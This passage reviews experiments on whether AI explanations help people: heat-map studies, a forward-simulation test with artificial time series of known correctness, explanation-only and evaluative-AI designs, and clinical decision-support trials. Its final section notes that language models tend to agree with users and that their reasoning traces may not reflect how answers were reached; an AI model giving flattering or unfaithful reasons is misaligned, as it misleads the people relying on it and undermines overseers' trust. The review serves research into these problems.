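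Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph with the network's prediction and confidence, and asked them to decide whether the prediction was correct. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from a second method, three similar training photographs from the predicted class, or a map that marked the most prominent object and had no connection to the classifier.

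On ImageNet photographs, including some subtly altered to fool the network, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.1% with the unconnected map. Grad-CAM's information about the classifier therefore made no measurable difference. The similar photographs raised accuracy to 76.1%. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match the full dataset, heat maps improved accuracy from about 85% to between 87% and 89%, though the unconnected map was among those that helped.

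One remedy is to use pictures that participants can't name. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 120 breeds of dog, and the birds in the Princeton study serve the same purpose. But a person who doesn't know what distinguishes two breeds may not be able to use a map that highlights the right place. None of the explanations improved accuracy on the full set of dog pictures, and two lowered it.

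Hiding the names of the options works better, because recognising the object then doesn't tell people which option to choose. When Kim and colleagues told participants the true class of the ImageNet photographs but left the four options unnamed, accuracy fell slightly, for example from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM on photographs the network classified correctly.

In their husky and fox experiments, Colin and colleagues made the model wrong in half of the examples, so someone who identified every animal correctly would predict the model's answer only half of the time. A group without explanations shows how much people can learn from the model's outputs alone, and the placebo group shows whether any map would have made people pay more attention. This combination is the strongest of the designs here, though a classifier in ordinary use would be right much more often.

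Researchers can also ask a question that people can't answer just by recognizing the object in the image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at heat maps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

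In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu and colleagues (2021) slow recognition by revealing the picture a little at a time, starting with 5%. This makes it easier to compare methods, but people are still identifying what is in the picture, not the model's reasons for its prediction.

### Automated scores and human results

If a computed score could predict which explanations help people, researchers would need far fewer experiments. Colin and colleagues compared their utility scores with Deletion, which masks pixels in order of their heatmap values and records how fast the model's score falls. The relation was weak and may have been negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the best on Deletion.

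This does not show that faithfulness is unimportant to users. Deletion may not measure faithfulness well, as Wang and Wang's result with random masking suggests, and the comparison covered only six methods. A fair test would need explanations whose correctness the researcher already knew.

Nguyen and colleagues correlated people's accuracy with scores for how well a map matches a box drawn around the object, including the Pointing Game and intersection over union. The highest correlation was 0.22, which would account for about 5% of the variation, and for most combinations of method and dataset it was close to zero. However, they used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Someone who sees a lorikeet labelled "lorikeet" will probably accept the label however bad the map is, so the map's quality had little chance to affect accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found almost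 no relation between such scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports, human performance and automated scores in a single experiment. They randomly assigned each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of three heat-map methods: Grad-CAM; LIME, which hides parts of a picture and measures how the output changes; and Guided Backpropagation, which produces images that look like drawings of an object's edges.

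Participants saw three photographs of one class with their heat maps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the network would classify correctly, and predicted which of six other photographs it would get right. They did this for 12 classes and afterwards rated their trust and satisfaction.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
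| Average error in the estimated percentage | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong guesses about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automated scores on which the method was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM was best for estimating the network's accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation had the best automated scores. Developers could therefore have chosen different methods depending on which of these measures they used.

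Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for guesses about single photographs it was significant only against LIME. Every participant had a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done just as well with the photographs alone.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps had better automated scores. Better scores on deletion, and on the share of heat inside a box around the object, went with better estimates for two of the methods. For several other scores, the relation was reversed. For example, people made better estimates when maps were less stable under small changes to the picture. I would not put much weight on any of these relations, because each rests on only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for the possibility that some classes were easier to judge.

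Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a shared goal. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what heat maps are for, which makes the maps hard to evaluate. A map that helps someone estimate a network's accuracy may not be the best one for revealing a bias or an individual mistake.

The 2022 experiments tested networks that are now old, and the 2025 study still used ResNet-50, the same design as the network in the fox experiment. The 2025 study supports the earlier finding that automated scores are poor indicators of which explanations help people, but it does not show how well people could guess a newer model's predictions from its explanations.

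## Testing explanations of known correctness on time series

The experiments on photographs could not establish whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model better, because the maps also differed in appearance and complexity, and nobody knew how faithful each one was. Baer and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", avoided both problems by making maps that looked alike and were wrong by a known amount.

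### Curves with a hidden rule

A time series is a sequence of values over time, such as a heartbeat trace. Baer and colleagues generated artificial ones with 200 points each. They began with a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a random amount at every step. Then they added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points long, at a random position.

The random walk has its own peaks and valleys, so someone looking at the curve alone would struggle to tell which one determines the class. With a step size of 0.15, the walk typically drifts by about 0.15 × √30, or 0.8, over 30 points, and the added peak is only 1 unit high.

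The researchers classified the curves by their own rule, without an AI, but presented the classes to participants as an AI classifier's decisions. Participants saw each curve with a heat map that supposedly showed which points had driven the decision.

The simulated classifier used only the 30 added points, so the researchers knew the right explanation with certainty, which is impossible with a trained network. They could therefore measure exactly how far a heat map was from that explanation.

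Because the curves were unfamiliar, participants could not guess the class by recognising what they saw, as they could with photographs. The heat map looked the same over a peak as over a valley, so participants could not infer the class from it alone and had to examine the curve underneath.

In the fully correct maps, the highlight covered the 30 points of the true region. For the other three levels, the researchers shifted the highlight left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the true region and the rest on uninformative points next to it. At 70%, the highlight moved nine points, so it shared 21 points with the true region and the two together covered 39, an intersection over union of 0.54.

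To imitate real heat maps, the researchers also added random noise to every map and smoothed it, so even a "100% correct" map had some colour outside the true region.

### What score would be unlikely under guessing

The 200 participants came from the online platform Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. About a third reported a technical background. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one level of correctness, which stayed the same throughout.

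In each of 20 training trials, participants saw a curve with its heat map, predicted Class A or Class B, and then learned the classifier's answer. The 20 test trials worked the same way, except that participants were not shown the answer. They still saw the heat map during the test, whereas Colin and colleagues had removed theirs.

Half of the test curves belonged to each class, so a participant who always chose A would score exactly 10 out of 20. One who guessed at random would score 10 on average but could do better by luck. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses. Of these, 15,504 have exactly 15 right answers, 4,845 have 16, and so on up to the single pattern with 20:

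P(15 or more) = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

Someone who guesses has nearly a 6% chance of scoring 14 or more, about a 2% chance of scoring 15 or more, and about a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more. By the usual 5% standard, 15 is therefore the lowest score that would be surprising. But if 50 people all guessed, about one would still reach 15, so a single such score in a group means little.

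### Accuracy at the four levels

The table gives the share of test curves for which participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer. Baer and colleagues published intervals for the differences between groups but not for the groups themselves. The intervals here were calculated from each group's mean, standard deviation and size. For the first group, the calculation is 69.0 ± 2.01 × 23.7/√51.

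| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Described the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62.3% to 75.7% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57.5% to 67.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 50.7% to 58.1% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 48.9% to 56.1% | 2 |

The researchers registered five comparisons before collecting any data. For each one, they tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct maps. They also tested whether they could rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 trials). The second test matters because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

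| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No loss above 10 points |

The drop at 70% and 55% is solid evidence that correctness can affect understanding. Since the researchers assigned people at random and changed only the position of the highlight, little else could have caused the drop. They did not correct for the five comparisons, but the three significant results would remain significant even after a strict correction.

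The comparison of 85% with 100% correctness is inconclusive. The true effect could be a loss of almost three answers in 20 or a slight gain. Baer and colleagues think a 15-point difference in correctness is plausible between real explanation methods, but a developer who raises a correctness score from 85% to 100% can't tell from this experiment whether users will benefit.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference, but a steady decline that stops at chance is a simpler explanation and fits just as well. The first two reductions in correctness lowered people's accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. The last lowered it by only 1.9 points, but at 70% correctness people were already within 4.4 points of chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

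The shape of the added peak may explain why a highlight with 70% of its length in the right place was nearly useless. If the peak is highest in the middle, a shift of nine points keeps the top inside the highlight but cuts off much of one side. The viewer then sees mostly a rise on one Class A curve and mostly a fall on the next, and the random walk distorts both.

### Failure with fully correct maps

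In the group with fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 test curves right. If all 51 had guessed, fewer than one would be expected to score that high, so nearly all of the 23 had learned something. Many of the other 28 scored close to chance, so the group's mean of 69% is not typical of either set of participants.

Those who learned did so early, and the group's average accuracy was reliably above chance within seven training trials. In the three other groups, average accuracy never clearly exceeded chance during training, although the 85% group did better than chance in the test.

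Baer and colleagues can't explain why so many people failed. One likely reason, as with the photographs of foxes, is that the map shows where to look without showing the rule. A participant has to examine the highlighted part of the series, consider its slope, height, roughness and shape, and work out that the rule depends on the direction of the bump. Some never looked at the series under the highlight. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups, including six who saw fully correct maps, wrote only about the heat map. Lack of effort may also have contributed, since the researchers could not supervise people online and the median participant finished in about 12 minutes.

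### Predicting well without knowing the rule

The latest version of the paper adds an analysis of these written answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it referred to local peaks or troughs. Among the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct maps, 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule, such as one about the overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

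Eleven people could not all have scored so high by luck. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, as people often do with faces. Others may have followed a different rule that usually gives the same answer, such as "it goes up in the highlighted part" instead of "there is a peak in the highlighted part". The written answers were also short, so the researchers may have misjudged a few.

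The second possibility is the most serious problem with using forward simulation to measure understanding. A person with a rule that usually works can score 80% or more and still be wrong about why the classifier makes its decisions. That may be harmless while the cases stay similar, but they would not know when to expect a mistake. Researchers could check for this by adding test curves for which the likely rules give different answers, such as a steep climb with a valley in the middle. Someone who relies on the climb would answer A, while someone who knows the classifier's actual rule would answer B.

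High accuracy in this task therefore shows that a person can use the explanation to predict the output. It is weaker evidence that they know the rule, and a low score doesn't prove that they don't. In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, slightly more than with perfect maps, but nine of the 17 got fewer than 16 curves right. Some of them may have been given too much credit for a brief mention of "peaks", but a person who knows the rule will also make mistakes if the highlight is partly in the wrong place.

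The main result is ambiguous because each participant had equally faulty maps in training and in the test, so poor maps could have stopped people from learning the rule or from applying it. Few participants described the rule correctly at 70% and 55%, which suggests that learning suffered at those levels. At 85%, applying the rule may have been the larger problem. Training everyone on perfect maps and giving some of them displaced maps in the test could separate the two effects.

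### When self-ratings tracked performance

After the test, participants rated five statements about the explanations. Among those shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's answers or describe its rule.

Among people shown fully correct maps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements. At lower levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly close to zero. When Baer and colleagues split the first group by performance, the correlation was weak among those with at least 16 right answers and absent among the rest. They suggest that self-ratings may be least informative for people who have not understood, which is where the ratings matter most.

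These correlations deserve less weight than the ratings. At 70% and 55%, scores varied only slightly more than they would if everyone had guessed, and ratings can't predict differences due to chance. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied a good deal, and the ratings still had little relation to them. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation is imprecise, and those for the two halves of the first group are even less precise.

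### A simulated classifier that is never wrong

The experiment's controlled design makes its results convincing but limits how far they extend. It introduced errors by shifting one block of highlighting sideways, whereas real explanation methods usually make other kinds of mistakes. They may scatter the highlight over many fragments or repeatedly favour the wrong kind of feature, which could confuse people more or less than a shift does. A real method is also hard to place on the scale from 55% to 100%, because its correctness score depends on which measure a researcher chooses.

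Every group had a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the curves alone. The poor maps may have been useless, or they may have drawn attention away from the part that mattered. A group without maps would have shown which, as it did in the experiments by Colin and colleagues.

The participants were lay people working on a task that had no meaning for them. Cardiologists reading real heartbeat traces would know which shapes to look for, and might notice that a highlight sat slightly beside the important one. But they might also predict the diagnosis from the trace and ignore the map. The results also concern only heat maps. A written explanation such as "the AI looks for a peak in this part of the curve" would have revealed the rule on the first trial, so the high failure rate with correct maps may reflect a weakness of heat maps more than of correct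 explanations in general.

The simulated classifier always followed the true rule, so a correct map was right about both the classifier and the task. In practice, a classifier can follow a different rule, as when a network detects a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it. A faithful map of that network would correctly show what it relies on but would be wrong as a guide to diagnosing the condition. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the model and of the explanation independently. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, found that explanations with correct content could mislead people into agreeing with an AI when its advice was wrong, so making an explanation's medical content more correct does not always make it safer.

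### Earlier experiments with right and wrong explanations

Three earlier experiments also manipulated correctness, but each compared only right explanations with wrong ones. They measured how well people did a task with the AI's help, not whether people could predict the AI.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds. Incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In a related workshop paper, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the same team gives the example of an AI that correctly names a cerulean warbler but describes the wrong features.

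In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and showed them a simulated chatbot's answers. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but claimed that the other words were colours when they were names of flowers. Students did worse when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation, and their confidence did not fall significantly. However, the misleading explanations came with different puzzles from the others, so some of the gap could be because those puzzles were harder.

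The largest of the three tested what people retained. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The others saw labels from the language model GPT-4o with no explanation, with an explanation that matched the label, or with one that did not. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

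People who had seen correct explanations got 72.5% of these right, compared with 63.3% after incorrect explanations, 65.4% after labels alone and 51.3% with no AI support. Spitzer and colleagues call the difference between correct and incorrect explanations significant, but its corrected p-value was 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had seen incorrect explanations did better than those who had worked alone, presumably because the labels had taught them something.

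The harm was clearer when participants had to describe the styles in words. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower for their descriptions (54.6%) than those who had seen only labels (62.4%). A language model graded the descriptions, so the result depends on the quality of its grading. But as with the curves, participants' descriptions did not match what they could do.

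In all three experiments, a "correct" explanation was one that suited the answer and the task. None of the researchers knew whether it described how a model had reached its answer, and the chatbot in the puzzle study had no model behind it. The three studies are therefore evidence that bad reasons can harm people even when the advice is good. Only the experiment with curves tests how far an explanation can depart from a known decision rule before people can no longer use the explanation to make predictions.

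## Giving people an explanation without a recommendation

In the studies of birds, puzzles and buildings, people saw the AI's answer next to its explanation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked whether people would choose better if the system showed only the explanation and left the choice to them, and whether they would learn something they could use later without the system's help.

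### Three questions about each fact

Participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Everyone answered 24 questions, three for each of eight facts, in random order:

- The pre-test question measured what the person already knew. Afterwards they learned only whether they were right.
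- The intervention question came with whatever help the experiment was testing.
- The post-test question came without help and measured what the person had learned.

Each participant experienced three designs, with the facts randomly assigned to the designs. Two of the designs were baselines without AI. With minimal feedback, people answered the intervention question and then learned whether they were right. With explanation feedback, they also read a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". In earlier research, people had learned no more from minimal feedback than from no feedback, but significantly more from explanation feedback. The two baselines therefore give a low and a high standard for judging the third design, which used AI and was different in each experiment.

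Gajos and Mamykina simulated the AI, which they called the Meal Assistant. It was always right, although the instructions described it as right "most of the time but not always". People who had its help did not find out whether their answer to the intervention question was correct.

The researchers measured improvement by normalised change, which compares a gain with the largest gain the person could have made, and a loss with the largest possible loss:

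change = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the score rose

change = (after − before) / before, if the score fell

change = 0, if the score stayed the same

Here "before" is the share of pre-test questions the person got right. "After" is the share they got right on the intervention questions when measuring immediate benefit, and on the post-test questions when measuring learning. Someone who gets one of three pre-test questions right and two of three post-test questions right has gained 1/3 out of a possible 2/3, so their learning score is 0.5. With eight facts divided among three designs, each person's score for a design rests on only two or three questions, so only the averages across people are very informative.

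| AI design | People | Benefit, AI | Benefit, minimal feedback | Learning, AI | Learning, minimal feedback | Learning, explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs helped people choose better at the time, but only people given the explanation-only design learned significantly more than those given minimal feedback. They learned about as much as people given explanation feedback. When people chose before seeing the advice, many then corrected their answers, but they didn't remember more afterwards. A replication of the explanation-only experiment with 270 people (the paper's introduction gives 300) confirmed every significant difference.

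No experiment directly compared the explanation-only design with either of the others. Most participants in the first two experiments were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. However, the replication used only volunteers, and the baselines gave similar results throughout, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Why an answer might get in the way of learning

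Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from the explanation because they had to use it. Someone who sees a recommended meal can choose it without reading the reason, but someone who sees only the sentence about avocados has to look for the avocado, connect it to the question and make a choice. The idea came partly from research on navigation displays. Two displays guided people equally well, but people whose map had no turn arrows learned more about their surroundings.

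Withholding the answer can't be the only thing that matters. In the explanation-feedback baseline, people had only two meals to choose from, so "Not quite" gave away the answer, but they still learned from the explanation that came with it. The own-choice-first design gave people nearly the same information in the same order, and they learned nothing extra. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice, or more to a human source than to an AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) also points out that the AI's explanation arrived before people knew whether they were right. Perhaps people learn from an explanation when they have a reason to read it, either to find the answer or to understand a mistake.

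The screen layout could also account for this result. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the correct meal in the other AI designs. Gajos and Mamykina consider this a minor influence, because people learned from explanation feedback without any such emphasis. But arrows pointing to a meal may still have drawn attention away from the explanation. Using the same arrows in every design would have settled the question.

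The assistant was always right, which makes the first two experiments more persuasive, because even perfect advice did not help people learn. But it also means that the third experiment did not test wrong explanations. A person who has to use a false statement to reach a decision might remember it just as well as a true one.

The participants had no special knowledge of nutrition, and nothing important depended on their choices. A doctor deciding on treatment might read the reasons carefully even when given a recommendation, so removing the recommendation might help less. The experiment also measured learning within a session of about six minutes, so it doesn't show how long people remembered the facts.

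People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, learned more from the explanation-only design. Across the original experiment and the replication, their learning score was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly in either baseline. This fits the idea that the design works by making people think.

Later studies show that people can learn even when they are shown the answer. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised cancer diagnosis with an AI that gave only the location of a nodule and the probability that it was malignant. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had practised without AI. This is presumably because the labelled cases served as examples, as the labels seem to have in the experiment with buildings.

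A better explanation may also help people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people learned more with AI than without it when explanations contrasted the AI's suggestion with another option, even though some suggestions were wrong. So although a recommendation can discourage learning, it doesn't always prevent it.

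### How much the sentence gives away

If only one of two meals contains avocado, the explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" nearly gives away which meal has more fat. The explanation-only design withholds the recommendation, but people can infer it in one easy step, which would count as leakage in a test of understanding. This may be why people benefited at least as much from the explanation alone as from a recommendation.

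The sentence also contains a general fact that applies directly to the post-test. A heat map over the avocado would not show anything about fat, so these results give little reason to expect people to learn from heat maps in the same way.

Whether such leakage matters depends on why the researcher is hiding the decision. In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the model decided, but in decision support it is the true one. If the Meal Assistant wrongly recommends a meal with olives for its protein and explains that olives are rich in protein, a person who picks that meal has predicted the system correctly but made a bad choice. A study can't distinguish these two outcomes if the assistant is always right.

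In decision support, making the right answer obvious is not a flaw in an explanation. It also matters little whether users can describe the model's reasoning, as long as they choose well and notice bad advice. But by that standard, an explanation-only design has to do better than the alternatives, including a plain recommendation and no AI at all.

### Miller's proposal

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that systems should do more than hide the recommendation. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, a system that hides its recommendation but explains it is still like Bluster, because the explanation concerns only the option the system prefers.

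Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". The system may rule out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the rest to examine, and the system then shows the evidence for and against each choice. In his example, a clinician examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three, and the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The clinician can then check the other diagnoses in the same way.

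The proposal draws on research showing that experts often use intuition to narrow the options, then look for evidence about each one. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The most successful formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, since people may like the idea of Prudence but not the extra work. Miller warns that users may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends Prudence's approach for important, infrequent decisions when people have time to explore.

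### Evidence about house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison of this approach with its rivals. They asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A model calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported a price range:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the feature in this price range / probability of the feature in the other ranges)

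Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have an excellent kitchen but only 20% of the others do. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so an excellent kitchen is evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which is evidence against a high price.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second, explanation-only group saw the same evidence but not the price range it referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three ranges, without a prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

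| Measure | Prediction and evidence | Explanation only | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes. People scored significantly better with evidence on all options than with either alternative, and took no longer.

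The explanation-only design reduced overreliance by about 20 percentage points, but people also followed the model much less when it was right. They chose its answer only about five points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For people given evidence on all options, the difference was about 22 points, so they were much better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

The explanation-only group probably did poorly because its explanations were hard to use. A positive weight for the age of a house means little if you don't know whether it supports a low price or a high one. Participants' written comments suggest they often ignored the evidence and relied on their own knowledge of houses. Le and colleagues note that the link between explanation and answer was more direct in the study of meals, which may explain the different results.

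Testing with a model that is wrong half of the time also gives an advantage to designs that make people follow it less. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right about 90 houses out of 100, the explanation-only design, which removes the prediction, would lose about 21 correct answers and gain at most two. Even showing evidence on all options would lose about six and gain at most two. People might trust a better model more, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the benefit depends on the model's error rate.

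Evidence can also mislead people when they get no recommendation. For one high-priced house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone in the group that saw evidence on all options and explained their choices in writing chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence.

### Experiments with less favourable results

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no such improvement. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals had an above-median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. One group saw the evidence for and against a high income immediately, while another could press a button to see each side, which was closer to Miller's idea of giving users control.

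| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with only four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. However, all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than those with only a recommendation or no help.

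About 63% of people who could request evidence opened it in every round, usually looking at both sides within seconds of each other. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 personal characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suggests they may have left some of the thinking to the system. They may also have described the AI's evidence instead of listing the characteristics it referred to.

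Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied the kinds of mistakes people make as well as their accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Some people worked alone, some received a recommendation with or without further help, and some explored evidence without a recommendation.

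The researchers separated people's ability to detect a theme from the amount of evidence they required before saying yes. Call the share of real themes a person accepts H and the share of false themes they accept F. The function Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, which is 0 for 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F))

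Suppose one person accepts 80% of real themes and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% and 20%. If half the themes are real, both people are right 70% of the time, and both have a sensitivity of about 1.1. But the first person accepts themes more readily, so their threshold is about −0.3, while the second person's is about +0.3.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people working alone, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people given a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.09 lower for those given only an explanation. The last difference was not significant. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small relative to the uncertainty, so this is only modest evidence that removing a plain recommendation helps people keep their own standards.

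It is also unclear whether a lower threshold was harmful. People tended to require a lot of evidence before accepting a theme, so the recommendations may have corrected some of that caution. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's example, a lower threshold means more false accusations. When screening for a dangerous disease, it could mean fewer missed cases. The effect on time is easier to assess, since people averaged 48.5 seconds without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one.

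Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not prevent the shift, but their "experts" were lay participants who knew more about this type of puzzle. The result may not apply to professionals who have worked in a field for years.

### Medical staff and the cost of withholding advice

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design with 35 emergency and trauma care providers from six health systems. In 12 simulated cases, the providers had limited time to decide whether an injured child needed a life-saving intervention, either a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They worked with no AI support, with an AI-generated summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation.

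Only the summary with a recommendation led to significantly more correct decisions than no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Neither kind of summary slowed people down. The summary alone was not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the study does not prove that adding the recommendation improved decisions. A summary of a patient's condition also differs from an explanation of a model's output. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that experts under time pressure do better without a recommendation.

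*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), describes a study of skin disease. Primary care providers performed best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation, which is the opposite of the explanation-only design. Non-experts also became more accurate with AI, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether or not the explanations were correct.

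The wrong explanations in that study came with predictions. There still seems to be no good test of how experts respond to a wrong explanation on its own. They might reject it more easily because no recommendation supports it, or they might miss the error because nothing on the screen shows which decision the explanation is leading them towards.

### Asking people to choose first

Another option is to show the recommendation, but only after the user has made a provisional choice. One reason to do this is that people in the skin study relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

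In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as asking people to choose before they saw the AI's advice reduced overreliance. But Miller notes that these measures did not significantly improve overall performance and that participants liked them least. People who have already made a decision may also reject good advice. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who decided first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate.

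Mastrianni and colleagues showed participants the recommendation at the end of each case, when many had already formed an opinion, so it worked as a check on their first decision. This timing is harder to control in a real resuscitation, where information keeps arriving and there may be no natural point at which to ask for a first choice.

Users also have to accept the design. The summary with a recommendation was the most popular format among the trauma care providers, but opinions were sharply divided. Some liked using the recommendation to check their decisions, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias them. Clinicians interviewed for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted the AI to confirm what to do when guidelines already determined it, and were more open to new information when a case was complex.

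## Judging the reasons that language models give

The sentences about avocados in the meal experiments were short and always true. A language model, a system that learns to generate text by training on huge amounts of it, can write several paragraphs in support of any answer, including a wrong one. Anyone can read these reasons, and unlike a heat map, they can name the feature that mattered. But it is hard to find out whether the reasons help.

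Language models give fluent reasons whether or not their answers are right. Developers train models to give responses that people like, and *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that models tend to agree with their users, so the reasons often fit what the reader already believes. A doctor might spot an invented finding in the reasons for a diagnosis, while a patient might find the same medical terms convincing.

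The reasons may also be unfaithful. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, without a record of the computation that produced the answer. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, in text called a reasoning trace. The trace may not show how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

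Written reasons are also prone to leakage, because they tend to state the answer. If the question is what time a clock shows, the reason "the clock shows noon" gives the answer, while a heat map can highlight the clock without revealing the time.

### Right and wrong answers to exam problems

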